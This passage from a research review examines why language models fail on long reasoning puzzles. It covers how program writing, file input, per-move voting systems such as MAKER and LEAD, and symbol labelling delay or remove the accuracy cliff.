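Newer models still have trouble with problems much longer than those they trained on. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short documents and tested it on documents 2 to 64 times longer. The plain model often scored highest in training but improved less on the long documents. A version that divided the text among separate calls, each short enough to be familiar from training, did almost as well on long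 documents as on short ones. The comparison slightly disadvantages the plain model because the team had to extend its context window artificially for the longest documents.

### New labels and smooth curves

When Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disk labels in Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell along a smooth curve. If the model's ability ended abruptly at the largest size it had practised, the curve should have had a break, but none appeared. Raju and Netrapalli present their error model as an alternative to both the "collapse" in the Apple study and the limits that Dziri and colleagues proposed.

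This evidence is weaker if longer problems become steadily rarer in the training data instead of stopping at a certain length, because accuracy could then also decline smoothly. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse with shuffled labels than on the standard puzzle, as the training-range explanation predicts, though the prompts differ in other ways. Both explanations could be partly right if familiarity lowers the error rate per step and accumulated errors produce the steep fall.

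### Unpublished training data

Nobody outside the companies that train leading models can directly check how hard the problems in the training data get. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "remain tightly bound to their training distribution", but they acknowledge that they could not examine the training data of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models. They used real-world graphs and proofs as a stand-in for that data, and the results fit their conclusion poorly. Performance on path finding collapsed only at depths that are rare in the real world, but performance on proof planning collapsed at common ones. If real-world depths set the thresholds, both collapses should have come at similarly rare depths.

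Models also train on more than web pages. Developers can generate puzzles of any size for reinforcement learning, and they may have added Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing after the Apple study drew attention to them. A later model's higher threshold could therefore reflect better general reasoning or practice on that puzzle.

Models with public training data offer a way around this. He et al. included one, OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, but did not search its data. A researcher could count the Tower of Hanoi solutions in that data by number of disks, measure the model's threshold, and then retrain it without the larger solutions. If the threshold dropped to the largest size left in the data, that would be strong evidence that the range of sizes seen in training sets the threshold. If it stayed the same, something else would have to be the cause.

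## Changes that delay or remove the cliff

Training on harder cases can raise a model's threshold. Experimenters can also change the task without changing the model, for example by asking for a program instead of a list of moves. Each change to the task removes some of the model's work, and if accuracy recovers, that work probably caused the failures.

| Change | Work it takes away from the model | Causes it should relieve |
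|---|---|---|
| Answer with a program | carrying out the steps | multiplying errors, rising error rates, lost state, early stopping |
| Load the data from a file | reading and copying a long prompt | error rates that rise with the length of the prompt |
| Ask for one or a few moves per call | continuing a long solution | rising error rates, lost state, early stopping |
| Vote on every move | getting each move right the first time | multiplying errors, if they are random |
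| Label every symbol | telling identical symbols apart | rising error rates, if faulty attention causes them |

A program can also relieve harder search if the model knows how to write one that does the searching.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The list itself has 32,767 moves and would take more than 300,000 tokens. The function can be very short:

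```lua
function solve(n, from, to, spare)
    if n == 0 then return end
    solve(n - 1, from, spare, to)
    print(n, from, to)
    solve(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
solve(15, "left", "right", "middle")
```

The models answered in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no percentages, and acknowledges running too few trials for firm numbers.

The result adds little to the pseudocode experiment by Shojaee and colleagues, which already suggested that models know the Tower of Hanoi method but make mistakes when carrying it out.

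Shojaee and colleagues reply that tool use does not test reasoning. That is fair if the question is how many steps a model can carry out by itself, because here the computer carries them out. The test also can't show a cliff, because adding disks no longer makes the problem harder for the model. To solve 16 disks instead of 15, it only has to change one number in the last line of its program.

Writing a program doesn't help in this way if a larger problem needs a longer program. In the chain-reaction tests by Peng and colleagues, the models were writing programs, and their scores still fell as the machines gained stages.

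### Searching with Python

River Crossing is a better test of programs because fewer people have published solutions to its harder versions. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave the puzzle to o4-mini with and without a tool for running Python code. Without the tool, o4-mini failed the version with five pairs and a three-person boat. It sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible", so a model's claim that a puzzle has no solution is poor evidence that it is unsolvable.

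With the tool, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved that puzzle and three smaller ones, usually by writing a breadth-first search of the possible crossings. Each of the ten people is on one of two banks, and so is the boat, so there are at most $2^{11}$, or 2,048, positions, which a computer can check almost instantly. The search explanation predicts this recovery, because the program does the backtracking that the model would otherwise have to write out.

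With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, there are about two trillion positions, and both models ruled out trying them all. GPT-4o wrote a program that followed a plausible pattern, but the pattern broke the rules. GPT-4o did not detect the error and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the crossings, found the mistake and switched to ferrying two couples across and sending one back.

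Khan and colleagues conclude that the cliff comes from making models work without tools. Their evidence is thin, since they describe individual conversations and give no success rates. The 20-pair puzzle doesn't show that tools are necessary either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 100-pair version in text alone. The five-pair puzzle is more informative, since Gemini also struggled with it in text.

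### Reading a graph from a file

The graph benchmark by Wang and colleagues separates the benefit of running a program from the benefit of a short prompt. The model writes a program in both conditions below, but the prompt contains the whole graph in one and only names a file containing it in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 15 models.

| Nodes | Graph in a file | Graph in the prompt |
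|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 50.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.7 | 21.1 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 11.5 |

The drop in the file column at 10,000 nodes comes mostly from scoring missing problems as failures, not from a late cliff. The benchmark has 202 tasks in two wordings each, which would make 404 problems per size. But the software that generates the graphs timed out on some tasks, so only 118 have a 10,000-node version. The other 84 would have supplied 168 problems, exactly the number of failed runs listed at this size for four of the models. The counts also match at 100 and 1,000 nodes.

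The main scores therefore seem to count missing problems as wrong answers, although Wang and colleagues attribute the failed runs to programs that exceeded a 60-second limit. Without the failed runs, the average is about 74% at 10,000 nodes, slightly higher than at 10 nodes. The tasks that still exist at that size are somewhat easier, so a small real decline is possible.

The comparison at 1,000 nodes is cleaner because only 16 tasks are missing. Accuracy was still 67% with the file but only 21% with the graph in the prompt. Part of the gap comes from prompts too long for the model to accept. Models also copied the graph correctly into their programs only 54.5% of the time. The gap varied by model. When o4-mini's run produced a result, it was right 86% of the time in both conditions, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 86% with the file to 36% with the graph in the prompt.

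Loading the graph from a file takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help a model work out what to compute. Many of the tasks combine several graph problems, such as deleting certain edges and then counting the separate parts that remain. Even when models could load the graph from a file, average accuracy fell from 70% on single problems to 48% on combinations of four.

### A few moves at a time

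When a model has to make the moves itself, the simplest change is to ask for fewer moves at once. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi with 3 to 10 disks, ten attempts at each size. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next request continued from where the last one ended. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks and above.

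In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. Each saw the other's latest moves and had to work out the current position from them. They struggled with four or more disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions and never finished. They also kept using many tokens on the larger puzzles, whereas token use in the first version dropped.

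The second version may have done worse because the model had to reconstruct the position, which would fit the state-tracking explanation. But the model also failed in the first version, where it was given the position, so the state can't be the whole problem. The prompts were close to the Apple originals, which give the rules of the puzzle but no method. A model that starts in the middle of the solution has to work out which part of the recursive plan it has reached, and that is harder than continuing a plan it has just written.

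### Voting on every move

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model both the method and the current position, and asked for one move per call. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model.

When the number of disks is even, the model moves the smallest disk to the next peg in the order left, middle, right, left if the last move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model needs only the position and the previous move, so move 500,000 is no harder to choose than move 5.

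With one call per move and an error rate $e$ of 0.1%, the chance of getting all $T$ moves right is only $(1-e)^T$, or about $10^{-456}$. So the system calls the model several times for each move and accepts an answer only when it is $k$ votes ahead of every other answer.

To see how much this helps, suppose there is only one possible wrong answer, which is the worst case because the wrong votes can't split. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence, with right and wrong swapped, in which it loses. The winning sequence contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $((1-e)/e)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. These are also the odds that the right answer wins the vote, and the chance of getting all $T$ moves right is

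$$\text{accuracy} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{k}\right)^{-T}.$$

When $e$ is small, this is almost the same as $(1-e^k)^T$. Voting replaces the error rate $e$ with roughly $e^k$, so a lead of three turns one mistake in a thousand into one in a billion. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Error rate per move | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
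| 0.1% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |

At an error rate of 10%, the system would need a lead of eight to succeed more than 95% of the time.

Voting delays the cliff but does not make it less steep. At an error rate of 0.1%, accuracy drops below one half between 9 and 10 disks without voting, between 19 and 20 when the winning answer must lead by two votes, and between 29 and 30 when it must lead by three. Each extra vote of lead delays the cliff by about ten disks.

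The system has to vote on single moves because voting on long answers rarely works. If the error rate is 1% per move, fewer than 1% of attempts at a block of 500 moves are entirely correct, so collecting enough usable votes would take about 150 times as much text as voting move by move. For a complete 20-disk solution, the right answer would practically never appear among the votes.

### What the million-move run shows

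The run is strong evidence that small, random errors can be enough to cause the failures on long puzzles. Once voting removed nearly all of GPT-4.1 mini's errors, adding disks made no difference, up to 20 disks. This also suggests that error rates rise in ordinary attempts because the model works through the solution in one long text.

The paper describes one complete run, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The voting record is more reassuring because the number of undecided moves fell steadily after the first three rounds, as the formula predicts. The answer would also have been the same if the system had accepted the first candidate to get three votes.

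Mistakes were not entirely independent, though. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, and the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. They therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, and asked the model again.

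Reliability on this scale requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million for 20 disks. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, but each added disk doubles the number of moves, so 30 disks would take about a thousand times as many calls as 20.

The experimenters also divided the task into steps and chose the rule in advance, and their software passed the position from one call to the next. They could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the correct move at every step. For most real problems, nobody knows the right way to divide the task or can check each step so easily. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the system to such cases by letting the model split a problem itself and vote on the split. They report promising but preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

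### Moves that voting can't fix

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is wrong more than half the time. If a model gets a move right in 40% of attempts, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. One such move is enough to ruin the whole solution, even if the others are reliable.

Pushkin and Abbé found that this happens in Checker Jumping. They compared three methods: writing the whole solution in one answer, restarting from the latest position whenever the model chose to stop, and using a separate call for each move. Every prompt included the rule to make any legal move that avoids three listed kinds of dead end, so a model that follows it doesn't have to search.

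Separate calls generally worked best, as Meyerson and colleagues also found. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger puzzles when it restarted from time to time. But each separate call sees only the current position, so if an earlier call got that position wrong, later calls have no history that would reveal the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Their own method, LEAD, gives the model some of that history back. It works as follows for each move:

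1. The system asks for the next move as many times as there are checkers of each colour. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already accepted.
4. The remaining sequences vote on the disputed move until one answer is three votes ahead.

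Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard for a model to make first can be easy when it follows earlier moves. In the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 runs, and how many tokens each solution took at the largest size.

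| Method | 11 checkers of each colour | 12 | 13 | Tokens per solution at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 14% | 0% | 0% | 460,000 |
| Separate calls with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7 million |

Most of LEAD's gain comes from starting at different positions. Removing that part lowers o4-mini's score at 13 checkers from 76% to zero, while removing only the look at later moves lowers it to 28%.

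Accuracy doesn't always fall as the puzzle grows. With separate calls and voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, all of those with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. No single collapse threshold fits these results, which make sense if success depends on whether a puzzle contains a move the model usually gets wrong. LEAD raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 100% at every size from 13 to 16 and to 80% at 17.

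The method uses many tokens. The puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195 moves, so seven million tokens is about 36,000 per move. At 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 needed more than 43 million tokens per solution, partly because its first answers were often the same wrong move and the system had to collect more of them. LEAD's vote will still pick the wrong move if the model is usually wrong from every nearby starting point.

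### Telling identical symbols apart

A simpler remedy may be to have software check each position the model writes down. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. On two of its hardest moves, it left out one checker from a long row of red ones, so the board was one square short. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake and added a blue checker. Software could catch both mistakes by counting the checkers, but LEAD has no such check.

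Every disk in Tower of Hanoi has its own number, so the puzzle has no rows of identical pieces. On this puzzle, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move, and it rarely got the new position wrong. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, or the squares, but they haven't tested either.

Raju and Netrapalli tried a similar idea on multiplication. If attention to irrelevant digits causes the errors, as they propose, a label on each digit should help by making the right one easier to find. Their prompt tells the model to rewrite each number as a polynomial, multiply the polynomials and turn the result back into a number. For 47 × 23, that gives

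$$(4x + 7)(2x + 3) = 8x^2 + 26x + 21,$$

and putting $x = 10$ gives 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. The power of $x$ next to each digit marks its place in the number.

With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied 7,869 by long numbers more accurately than either it or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The result fits the attention explanation, but the new prompt also prescribes a method and makes the model write out more intermediate steps, and either could have helped without the labels. Testing a prompt with the same steps but no powers of $x$ would show how much the labels contribute.
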